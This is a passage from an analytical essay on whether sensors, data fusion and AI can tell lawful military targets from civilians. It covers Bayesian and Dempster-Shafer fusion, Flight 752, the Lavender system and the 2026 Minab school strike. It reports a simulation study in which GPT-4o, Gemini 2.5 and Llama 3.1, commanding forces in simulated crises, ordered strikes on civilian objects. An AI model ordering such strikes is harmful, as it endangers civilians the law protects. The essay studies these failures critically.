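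A second test concerns recognising a vehicle again after losing sight of it. Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026), in *Front-to-Back*, showed people and seven vision-language models a civilian vehicle from the front and asked them to pick out the same vehicle, seen from behind, from at least three candidates. People were right 94.0 per cent of the time. The models were clearly less reliable and did not consistently beat ordinary image-matching software. Every model tested both with and without reasoning before answering did better with it. A system would need to recognise vehicles this way to give the warning Lewis proposes, that the vehicle on the screen may no longer be the one the crew was following.

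Unlike an ordinary recogniser, these models can leave an object unidentified or describe one that is not on any list. The model in the Dutch test could not, because it had to choose the closest match from a fixed set of descriptions, much as a conventional network does. The Dutch team also used vision-language models to look for conditions in which a recogniser failed. One model grouped test images by their surroundings, and another described each group in words for engineers to review. This worked for artificial snow, rain and similar faults in pictures of dogs. With military vehicles, the descriptions overlapped too much to replace a human inspector, but a rough list of suspicious conditions could still help testers decide what to photograph next.

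### The case for distinctive targets

The low benchmark scores may understate how well ATR would work in a weapon with a simple task. In the Chinese benchmark, software has to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart, including small cars of different makes. Confusing two of them would not matter to a weapon that only has to separate tanks from cars. The benchmark contains no tanks, so its accuracy figure of 33.6 per cent in new places cannot be used to estimate how often the software would mistake a car for a tank.

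Distinctive objects should be easier to recognise. A warship is large, has a characteristic outline and floats on a fairly uniform background. A main battle tank has tracks, a turret and a long gun. The vehicle-only result on MSTAR shows that a radar image of a vehicle and the ground close to it can hold enough detail to tell even similar types apart. The Dutch results suggest that broad groups of military vehicles are often recognisable in wartime video without special training. Air defence radars are easiest while they are transmitting, because a weapon can home in on their signal without an image. Once the crew switches the radar off, the weapon has to recognise the truck and its antenna from an image.

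An object's surroundings can help a weapon even more than the object itself. According to Manson, American planners think that in a war at sea, a weapon may only need to detect that something is there if commercial ships have had time to leave the area. As in Schmitt's empty desert, the weapon's accuracy at identifying what it finds then hardly matters, unless a fishing boat has stayed behind or a friendly vessel comes through.

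There is still little published evidence on ships. A successful demonstration shows that software can recognise a destroyer, but it gives no error rate. Shaya also mentions separate work on satellite radar images in which location and size explained much of what the software had learned about ships. Size is a sensible clue to a ship's type, but relying on location is dangerous because the software could mistake a ferry for a warship in waters where the training images showed only warships.

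### A test that could settle it

The disagreement between the critics, Arkin and the ICRC depends on two facts that one trial could measure: how often a recogniser classifies a harmless object as a target in a place that is new to it, and whether anyone can tell beforehand that the place is too unfamiliar for it to work reliably.

An independent tester would choose several regions and seasons that the developers had not used, and keep the images and answers secret. The scenes would contain military vehicles of known types, but not the individual vehicles used in development. They would also contain a few types missing from the library, decoys, and above all thousands of ordinary cars, tractors, buses and lorries. A separate team would camouflage the targets and try to deceive the software. The tester would also include scenes with the vehicle removed, because software that still reports a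 tank there has learned to recognise the background instead of the vehicle.

Before each scene, a commander who knew the software's training history and the planned angle, terrain and weather would have to say whether the weapon was fit to use. The software would separately give a confidence score and could reject the object. Analysts would judge the same images in the time they would have in a real operation. The developers would fix the threshold for firing in advance, and the tester would publish the number of harmless objects that scored above it, as well as the overall accuracy. By the rule of three, the software would have to judge 3,000 varied civilian vehicles without a mistake to show a false positive rate below one in 1,000 for the conditions the commander had approved.

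If the software rarely made such mistakes, even in scenes the commander had rejected, Arkin's prediction would look right for vehicles. If it made them only in those scenes, the ICRC's limits on place and time would have a solid technical basis. Frequent high-confidence mistakes in approved scenes would support Sharkey and Human Rights Watch, because the commander would not have expected them and the software would not have flagged them.

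## Does combining more sensors prevent misidentification?

A recogniser that fails in unfamiliar terrain might still be safe if a radar, a radio receiver and an IFF query revealed its mistakes. Arkin expects machines to gain a lot from combining such sources. Mathematically, he is right if the sources' errors are independent. If one cause can produce errors in several sensors, adding more may increase a system's confidence without improving its accuracy.

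### When independent reports agree

Suppose a force tracks one hostile object for every 4,000 friendly ones, about the ratio in Iraq in 2003. Its radar is 20 times more likely to give a "hostile" reading for a hostile object than for a friendly one. By Bayes' rule, one such reading raises the odds that an object is hostile from 1 to 4,000 to 20 to 4,000, a probability of about 0.5 per cent. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality agrees, the odds rise to 400 to 4,000, or about 9 per cent. A third raises them to 8,000 to 4,000, or 67 per cent, so three mediocre sensors together can identify a probable target when no single one could.

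Sensors are "independent" here if a mistake by one about a friendly object does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Good sensors will still usually agree, because they are observing the same object. Extra sensors help less if their mistakes are linked. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.5 per cent.

Most real sensors fall somewhere in between. Suppose each sensor identifies every hostile object as hostile, along with 5 per cent of friendly ones, which gives the ratio of 20. Suppose also that a tenth of the false reports come from something that causes every sensor to make the same error, such as a friendly jet flying the way an attacker would.

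| Sensors reporting "hostile" | All errors independent | A tenth of false reports shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

In the third column, the fourth sensor adds almost nothing. The shared cause affects 0.5 per cent of friendly objects, or 20 in every 4,000, and any number of sensors will all report those 20 as targets. With one real target among the 4,000, the probability that a reported object is the real target can never exceed 1 in 21. Engineers would gain far more by finding the shared cause than by buying another sensor. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile before the F/A-18 was lost may be an example, since they used the same kind of radar and software. Adding a thermal camera to a radar would usually help more than adding a second radar.

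Nausner and Hubner (2026), in *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion*, simulated seven sensors used to identify three types of threat, such as explosives or chemical weapons. Multiplying the evidence from the sensors identified the type correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a vote among the sensors, and accuracy rose steadily as they added sensors. But the calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Nausner and Hubner call this assumption "very strong" and have not yet tested it on real data.

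### One report counted twice

A network can create dependence even between good sensors. Suppose a ship's radar labels a track hostile and the ship sends the label to a second ship, which broadcasts it as its own. If the first ship's computer treats the broadcast as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 20 again. The probability rises from 0.5 per cent to 9 per cent, although no sensor has observed the object a second time. Another round trip raises it to 67 per cent. Computers can discard such repeats if every report includes the name of the original sensor and the time of the observation, but not if a station along the way passes on only its combined conclusion.

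Position estimates have the same problem. Averaging two independent estimates, each with a typical error of 300 metres, reduces the error to 300/√2, or about 212 metres. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the error is still 300 metres, but the computer calculates it as 212 metres and may reject a correct report from another source as too far away.

Covariance intersection is a way to combine estimates when nobody knows how much they depend on each other. For a single coordinate, let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the variances (squared typical errors) of the two estimates. The combined variance *P* comes from

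1 / *P* = *w* / *P*₁ + (1 − *w*) / *P*₂

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If both variances are 300², *P* is also 300² whatever the weight, so a copied report can never look like extra precision. The price is that a truly independent report adds no precision in this case either.

An enemy can also put false reports into a network. In tests described in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), a single compromised source put false tracks into the shared picture. When the fusion system also estimated how much to trust each source, it detected the attack.

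### When nothing replies

As in the Gettysburg example, how much a missing IFF reply proves depends on how often other aircraft also fail to reply, which varies by type of aircraft. If every enemy aircraft and one in 50 friendly fighters fail to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds of an enemy over a friendly fighter by 50. It doesn't help distinguish an enemy from an airliner, because airliners never answer encrypted queries. A program that groups fighters and airliners together as "friendly" and applies the fighters' failure rate to both will treat every airliner as suspicious.

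Ten unanswered queries may also provide little more evidence than one, because a transponder without power won't answer any of them.

*Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026), a paper on identifying low-flying aircraft, distinguishes failing to identify an aircraft from misidentifying it. In the system it proposes, failures to identify come mainly from weak signals and obstacles, which have nothing to do with whose aircraft it is. Fusion software could make the same distinction by recording a missing reply as "no identity yet" and raising its estimate that the aircraft is hostile only if it has data on how often friendly and civilian aircraft fail to reply.

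### When the reports conflict

Bayesian methods divide all the probability among the possible explanations. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a sensor's report can also assign part of the belief to "unknown". Dempster's rule combines two reports by multiplying every part of one by every part of the other, discarding the products of parts that contradict each other, and scaling up the rest to total 100 per cent.

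Either method can give an absurd result when sensors conflict. Suppose an object must be an airliner, a friendly fighter or an enemy missile. A radar gives 99 per cent to "airliner" and 1 per cent to "missile". A receiver that detects radar emissions gives 99 per cent to "fighter" and 1 per cent to "missile". Each sensor gives zero to the other's most likely answer, so "missile" is the only possibility left. Dempster's rule gives it 100 per cent, and so does Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities, although each sensor gave it only 1 per cent. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made a similar example famous decades ago.

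The table shows what happens when the sensors are less dogmatic.

| Reports and method | Airliner | Fighter | Missile | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, either rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each sensor gives 0.1% to the type it had ruled out; Bayes | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Each sensor leaves 10% unknown; Dempster | 46.8% | 46.8% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Each sensor leaves 10% unknown; discount for conflict, then average | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 82.9% |

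A tenth of a percentage point of doubt is enough to make the Bayesian answer reasonable. Bayes' rule can also account for how common each type of object is. If only one object in 4,000 is a missile, the 4.8 per cent probability that this one is a missile falls to about 0.003 per cent. Dempster's rule leaves out this base rate unless someone enters it as another report.

The last row uses the method from *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026). The method measures the conflict between the two reports by multiplying each belief in one by every contradictory belief in the other and adding up the products. Here the conflict is 81 per cent, so the method moves 81 per cent of each sensor's belief to "unknown" and then averages the results. For a weapon, 83 per cent "unknown"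 is the most useful answer in the table, because it is a clear reason to hold fire and look again.

Suttorp and colleagues chose averaging because Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, and two cameras watching the same scene are not independent. Averaging avoids counting the same evidence twice, but when two equally confident reports agree, the average is no more confident than either one. It therefore loses the benefit of multiplying evidence from independent sensors. To choose well between the two methods, designers need to know how dependent their sensors are.

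### Two objects merged, or one split

All these calculations assume that the reports concern the same object. In the earlier example of track correlation, two radars' reports on one aircraft typically differed by 424 metres along a line. If the computer joins only reports within 424 metres of each other, it will wrongly split about a third of the true pairs. A limit of 850 metres cuts that to about 5 per cent, but the computer will also merge more reports of separate aircraft.

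Merging two aircraft into one track can give an enemy a friendly identity, or the reverse. Splitting one aircraft into two tracks is also dangerous. The IFF reply attaches to only one of the tracks, and the other appears as an unidentified object flying close by. Queries to that object will never get a reply, because there is no aircraft there.

Cars that share sensor data by radio have the same difficulty. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, simulated a motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre and used covariance intersection to combine the reports. When half the vehicles shared data, a car could locate more than 97 per cent of the others within 300 metres. But the combined picture also contained "ghost objects" that did not exist. These appeared even when the shared data was accurate, and became a serious problem when it was not. The sky is usually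 less crowded than a motorway, but air defences also face enemies who try to confuse their sensors.

American systems often failed to match tracks in 2003, partly because of technology and partly because Pentagon regulations limited track correlation. Larry Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board on those limits in March 2004.

Old data makes matching harder. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so the computer has to predict where it is now. The prediction will be good if the jet flies straight, but off by about a kilometre if it has turned at 2 g. Mohammadisarab and colleagues cite earlier work showing that delays matter little for cars once the software corrects for them, but a jet can stray farther from its predicted position in ten seconds than a car in a lane can. On the Gettysburg, old IFF replies were sometimes shown as current. An old reply is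 worse than no reply if the computer attaches it to whatever is now in that place.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops and put its air defences on their highest alert. About four hours later, a Tor-M1, a Russian-made missile vehicle operated by the Revolutionary Guards, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then blamed human error.

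The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) attributes the first mistake to misalignment. The crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its system with north, which added 107 degrees to every direction on the operator's screen. The airliner was to the south-east, at a bearing of 143 degrees, where the airport was. The screen showed it at 250 degrees, towards Iraq. It was flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees, but appeared to be flying north-east, towards Tehran, on a course of 52 degrees. (The two courses differ by only 103 degrees, so the published figures do not quite agree.)

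An error this large makes track correlation fail. At a range of 12 kilometres, rotating the picture by 107 degrees shifts an aircraft's displayed position by about 19 kilometres. Civil radar was receiving the airliner's transponder normally, but a computer that compared the two pictures by position would have found an airliner leaving the airport and a separate, unknown object coming from the south-west, with the transponder identity attached only to the first. Much smaller errors can also prevent correlation at long range, since an error of one degree shifts the position of an aircraft 100 kilometres away by about 1.7 kilometres.

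Sharing data is also one of the best ways to discover a misalignment, because a misaligned system shows every aircraft off by the same angle. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to tell a coordination centre about the target, but the message did not get through. The defence network had approved the flight about 20 minutes earlier, and Janes, a defence publication, suggests the centre might have noticed the alignment error if it had received the message. The operator classified the airliner as a threat and fired 20 seconds after trying to report it, without the required permission.

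The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the vehicle was probably misaligned and that the operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target. For the misalignment, it uses the figure of 105 degrees from Iran's final report of March 2021. The main disagreement is over how much the misalignment explains.

The Iranian factual report presents the misalignment as the first in a chain of events that later included the operator's wrong identification and unauthorised shot. The Canadian experts point out that rotating the picture changes only directions, so the airliner's speed and climb should have looked the same, and a cruise missile attacking the city would not normally be climbing. However, they did not know how precisely this vehicle displayed altitude, so the operator may have had less information than their argument suggests.

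The two governments also disagree about whether anyone could have caught the error earlier. Iran's final report says the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and kept it on standby until 6:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If its radar was off, the crew had no earlier departures to compare with the wider picture. The Government of Canada doubts that a unit on the highest alert would have stayed on standby, and adds that such a short move would not normally require realignment. It thinks the vehicle was probably working for most of the six hours after it arrived. Nine flights left the airport that night before Flight 752, four of them after the reported move, and each would have given commanders a chance to notice that the vehicle's directions were wrong.

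Canada's objection to the standby claim is persuasive, but its investigators had no access to the vehicle's recordings or its crew. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Iran was investigating its own armed forces and left the military causes out of its final report. The agreement on misalignment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Canadians took the angle from Iran and checked only that it was consistent with the vehicle's design and other information. Independent confirmation would have to come from the recordings, which Iran has not released.

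IFF may also have been useless. Experts told the Canadian team that Russian IFF equipment transmits its queries in a different radio band from the one airliners use. If the vehicle had that equipment, Flight 752 could have had a working transponder and still never replied. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the IFF equipment was fitted or switched on.

### Measurements with and without fusion

A public test from 2026 shows how combining sensors can increase false alarms. Suttorp and colleagues ran drone-detection software on paired colour and thermal video, first with each camera alone and then with both. The table below gives the results from the test videos, and its last column gives the likelihood ratio, the first percentage divided by the second.

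| Cameras | Drone reported when present | Drone reported when absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85.1% | 5.6% | 15 |
| Thermal | 89.5% | 10.9% | 8 |
| Both, combined | 94.8% | 30.7% | 3 |

The combined system missed half as many drones as the thermal camera did, but its reports were much weaker evidence that a drone was present than those of either camera alone. The system treats a camera's failure to detect a drone as missing information, not as evidence that no drone is there, so it reports a drone whenever either camera does. This rule makes sense if missing a drone is worse than raising a false alarm.

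Requiring both cameras to agree would reduce false reports but miss more drones. If their errors were independent, the pair would find about 76 per cent of drones and give false reports in about 0.6 per cent of empty frames, a likelihood ratio of more than 120. The real ratio would probably be lower, because the cameras share a view and the same bird can fool both. Even so, whether the system requires a detection from either camera or from both can matter more than whether it has a second camera at all.

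The size of the increase in false alarms is doubtful. At 30.7 per cent, the combined rate exceeds the sum of the two single rates, which should be impossible for an "either" rule on the same frames. The researchers probably scored the cameras on different sets of empty frames, since a drone is sometimes visible to only one of them. There was also only about one empty frame for every 73 with a drone. The test could not show whether discounting for conflict helps, because the cameras almost never contradicted each other.

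It also measured only whether a drone was present, which is much easier to determine than whose it was. A military trial of identification would have to test each sensor alone and then the combined system against the same friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft, and count how many friendly and civilian aircraft each setup misidentified as hostile. The trial should include misaligned radars, delayed messages and failed transponders, because fusion is most likely to fail under such conditions.

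## Can sensors tell civilians and protected objects from lawful targets?

Better sensors and data fusion can identify objects more reliably, but whether an attack is lawful often depends on other facts. Sensors do well when an object's type determines whether it is a lawful target, as it nearly does for a tank. They do much worse when that depends on what people are doing inside a building, what they intend, or whether they can still fight. Soldiers also have to infer these things, and often get them wrong.

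### What the law requires

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on an object must offer a military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may therefore stop being a lawful target once an army no longer needs it, even though it looks exactly the same.

| Legal test | What a sensor could measure | What someone must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Military by nature | Shape, size, heat and radar emissions | Whose it is, and whether it still works |
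| Military by location | The position of a hill or bridge | Whether either side needs it for an operation |
| Military by purpose (intended future use) | Deliveries and building work | What the enemy plans to do there |
| Military by use | Vehicles, people and radio traffic at the site | What is happening inside, and whether it is still happening |
| A civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | A weapon, movements, shots | What the act is meant to achieve, and for which side |
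| A fighter surrendering | Raised hands, a white flag, a dropped weapon | Whether he means it |
| A fighter incapacitated by wounds | Posture, movement, perhaps breathing | Whether he can still fight |

In cases of doubt, people are presumed to be civilians, and a similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilians, such as schools, houses and places of worship. The Protocol sets no percentage for doubt, so anyone who programs either rule into a weapon has to choose one. A recogniser's confidence score is a poor measure of this doubt, because a score of 99 per cent for "man with rifle" indicates high confidence that the man has a rifle, not that he is a lawful target.

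The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, although the United States accepts much of its content as customary law. In 2023 the Pentagon added a presumption of protection for people and objects to its law of war manual. Governments also disagree about what the tests mean. American lawyers count some "war-sustaining" industries as military objectives, and from 2015 American aircraft bombed lorries that carried oil for the Islamic State group. Many other lawyers think that paying for a war is too remote from fighting it. Two armed forces could therefore identify the same oil lorry correctly and still disagree about whether it is a lawful target. Colijn and Podar point out that a change in legal definitions can make a trained classifier less accurate, even if its images have not changed.

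### A tank, an armed man, a wounded soldier and a school

A tank in open desert is the easiest of these cases because it is military by nature and there are no civilians nearby to confuse with it. The system must still determine whose tank it is and whether attacking it would offer a military advantage. Attacking a burnt-out hull would offer none, and Project Maven's early algorithms could not tell an intact tank from one without a turret. The crew may also be surrendering. In January 1991, Iraqi tanks reportedly opened fire near Khafji after approaching Saudi positions with their turrets turned backwards, which coalition troops had taken as a sign of surrender. Even precise sensor measurements of the turret angles would not have revealed what the crews intended.

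An armed man who may be a farmer or a guard is much harder to classify. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if his act meets three conditions: it is likely to cause a certain kind of harm, such as damage to military operations or injury to civilians; it causes that harm directly; and its purpose is to help one side against the other. A guard who shoots at bandits does not meet the last condition. Under the same guidance, a member of an armed group whose continuing job is to fight is a lawful target even between battles, but the group's accountant is a civilian.

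Suppose 1,000 men in a district carry rifles and 50 of them are fighters. Even if a sensor detects rifles perfectly, a man it finds carrying one has only a 5 per cent chance of being a fighter. Now suppose a fifth of the fighters dig beside the road at night, and so do 1 per cent of the other armed men, who may be clearing irrigation ditches. The diggers will include about 10 fighters and 9.5 others, so an armed man seen digging has about a 51 per cent chance of being a fighter. A sharper picture of him digging will not raise that probability. The operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a view of what goes into the hole.

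The Protocol protects a wounded soldier once he is unable to defend himself, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A thermal camera can show that he has fallen, dropped his weapon and stopped moving. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a competition for drones and robots that find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance, so machines may become fairly good at this. But a healthy soldier hiding from a drone also lies still, and a man who crawls away may be looking for help or reaching for a grenade. A soldier's status can also change after launch, so a weapon that keeps checking and can abort its dive has an advantage over an artillery shell.

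The protection applies to anyone whom the attacker recognises, or "should" recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. It is unclear how this works when no person is watching. What a reasonable attacker would have recognised is a more sensible standard than what the weapon's own camera could show, which would let an army reduce its duties by buying a worse camera. The reasonable-attacker standard would be a strong argument against sending a weapon to fight infantry if it cannot recognise the wounded.

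When a school stands beside a barracks, it is hard to tell what the building is used for and where the military site ends. Satellite pictures may show a playground, a separate gate and children arriving in the morning, but soldiers storing ammunition in the classrooms can look the same from above as soldiers who only live next door. The school keeps its protection if the soldiers only live nearby. It may become a military objective for as long as they store ammunition there, though the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to the children against the military advantage.

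### People rely on cues too

Nobody can see legal status. A soldier infers it from clothes, weapons, behaviour and context, and a camera can record most of these too. This is a reply to some critics who conclude from cases like those above that no machine could ever apply the rule of distinction.

People also make deadly mistakes when they have good information. In August 2021, American analysts watched a white Toyota move around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber and his water containers for explosives. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages who had walked towards them shirtless, one holding a white cloth on a stick. According to the army's inquiry, a soldier felt threatened and opened fire, killing two of them. The third was killed after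 a commander had ordered the troops to stop shooting. Fear of an ambush would not affect a program, so one that recognised a white flag and bare chests might have held fire.

The strong claim is therefore wrong, or at least unproven. But supporters of the reply sometimes overstate it. It shows that people make mistakes, not that machines do better, and it leaves out what people can do besides looking. A soldier at a checkpoint can shout a question, fire a warning shot, or ask someone who knows the village. A robot could do some of this too, and Arkin's argument that it can take the risk of waiting is strongest here. Nor does a person have to be present to receive a surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone while its operators watched on a screen. But few weapons are built to communicate with people, and a missile with ten seconds left to fly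 has to rely on the evidence it already has.

### What the experiments cover

Few published tests measure whether AI can judge if a person or object is a lawful target. The satellite-image test *RRS-10K* came close. Its vision-language models confused places with similar functions, but it did not cover whether those places were lawful targets. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead examined how models choose targets, putting GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in command of forces in 90 simulated crises. All three ordered strikes on civilian objects. Llama averaged about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9.

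Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The large gap between two models of the same period is more informative because it suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. But the study tested judgement in a simulated crisis, not whether a model could tell from sensor data that a building was a school.

No public experiment seems to have tested AI models on recordings of people in a conflict and scored the answers against the people's true status. The main obstacle is that the true status of people in real footage is often unknown. Armies could get round this by using the exercises they already run, in which actors play farmers, guards, insurgents and casualties, because the organisers know who everyone is. Armies could record an exercise with the sensors a weapon would carry, give the recordings to soldiers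 and to software, and compare their mistakes. Poor results would be a clear warning, but actors would be less varied than real people, so doing well on the test would not prove much about performance in a war.

### Lavender and its 10 per cent error rate

The best-known attempt to infer on a large scale whether people are civilians or fighters is an Israeli system called Lavender. Most public information about it comes from an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members, such as which WhatsApp groups they were in and how often they changed phones, and searched for them in other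 people. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The Israeli army disputes this description. It says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An Israeli intelligence officer had described similar software in a public lecture in 2023, which makes the anonymous accounts more credible. But the error rate comes only from Abraham's sources, and the army has published no figures of its own.

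According to those sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found it was right about 90 per cent of the time, and the army then approved its wide use. If the sample was 300 people, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 percentage points either way. Among 37,000 names, between about 2,500 and 5,000 people would then have been wrongly marked.

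The definition of "error" matters more than the sampling. A mark counted as correct if the person was affiliated with an armed group, according to the other intelligence that the staff consulted. That differs from the legal test in several ways:

- Affiliation is broader than fighting. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.
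- The check covered only people whom Lavender had marked. It could not show how many fighters the system missed.
- Bystanders did not count. Abraham's sources said that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior member. A strike that killed one member and his whole family would have added nothing to the error rate.
- The threshold moved. The sources said that the number of people marked depended on where officers set it, and a rate measured at one setting does not apply at a lower one.

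Lavender's known mistakes followed from its method. It reportedly marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone a militant had once owned. Their communication patterns resembled those of militants, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily have distinguished them.

The base rate matters as much here as it did for Patriot. If Lavender scored 2.3 million people and wrongly marked 3,700, it was wrong about only one in every 600 people who were not members. But because members were a small share of the population, one in ten of the people it marked was not a member, even by the army's own generous definition. An automated weapon that accepted the list as proof of status would have repeated all of these mistakes, however accurately it recognised a face or a phone.

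### No-strike lists and emblems

Armed forces can also record which places they must not attack. American forces keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, churches and mosques. A weapon can instantly compare its target's coordinates with such a list, without having to recognize a school. This check is probably the most useful protection available for fixed buildings, and Arkin's ethical governor worked in a similar way when it blocked an attack on a cemetery.

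But lists go out of date as buildings change use. Suppose that 2 per cent of the buildings in a target database change use each year and nobody updates the records. After seven years, about 13 per cent of the records will be wrong. Many of those buildings will still be lawful targets, but some will have become homes, clinics or schools. A missing entry on a no-strike list is also ambiguous, much like a missing IFF reply. The place may be military, or nobody may have added it to the list.

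The advantage of emblems is that the information comes from the protected place itself. Medical units may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and an annex to the Protocol allows materials that thermal or other sensors can recognise. Medical aircraft may also identify themselves by radio and transponder. Software can easily recognise a large red cross, but dust or darkness can hide it, an enemy can misuse it, and many hospitals will not display one if they expect to be attacked. The Protocol provides no emblem for schools.

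The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, a cryptographically signed mark intended mainly to protect the computers and networks of hospitals and aid organisations from cyberattacks. One design, ADEM, lets an attacker check for the mark without revealing that it is about to attack, since no armed force would use a check that gave away its targets. In principle, buildings could also broadcast a signed message. The signature would make the mark hard to forge, but it could not prove that a hospital's basement contained no weapons. If the power failed, the signal would disappear, and a weapon could not tell from the missing signal whether the building was protected.

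### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). It puts the total at no more than 168, but Iranian state media have also given higher figures.

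The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next to it, but Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than ten years before the strike. Satellite images showed the change. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances, added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. Sensors had therefore provided strong evidence of civilian use for years.

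In 2019, at least one American analyst recorded that the site had changed, but did so in a software tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. This was an unusually simple failure of data fusion, since two records of the same building were never combined.

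The no-strike list did not help either. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which stopped its work on updating the list. Bryant had an obvious interest in defending his old office, but the target developers' information did not include the school, which supports his general point.

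Three sources told CNN that senior commanders also ignored alerts in the target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives the reason as "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If that is right, commanders ignored alerts about the kind of doubt that the law requires an attacker to resolve.

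Time pressure is a weak excuse for failing to check a building that had stood in the same place for years. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each target with a recent picture and a public map, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 500 hours, or about a week for 13 people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the strike broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, even if nobody meant to hit a school. It adds that no one has produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds at the time. Hegseth had alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but that general allegation does not show how this school was being used.

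The official findings are still incomplete. By 11 March, investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. Cohen found that by early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay was due to failures going back years. In mid-October the Pentagon had still not published the report, and defence officials reportedly intended to withhold it until after the November elections, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*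 (2026). President Trump has said he does not think anyone will ever be able to say what happened.

### Whether AI played a part

Suspicion fell on AI within days, because American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude, to plan strikes very quickly. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, and matched targets with the units best placed to strike them. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

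No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and its sources were describing the usual procedure more than this particular case. Later reports about the old database fit their account well, but do not establish whether Maven ranked the target or whether Claude summarised any document about it.

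The accounts so far suggest that the missile hit the intended building. If nobody had checked what the building was now used for, even software that recognised buildings perfectly would not have prevented the strike. Air Force Times links the strike to Maven's 60 per cent accuracy at identifying objects, which is misleading for this reason.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. A system that produces targets faster than people can check them makes them more likely to miss an old error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible. On this view, the software's design was part of the problem even though it worked as intended, much as on the Vincennes. How much speed mattered in Minab depends on whether commanders would have heeded the alerts given more time, which only the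 unpublished interviews could show.

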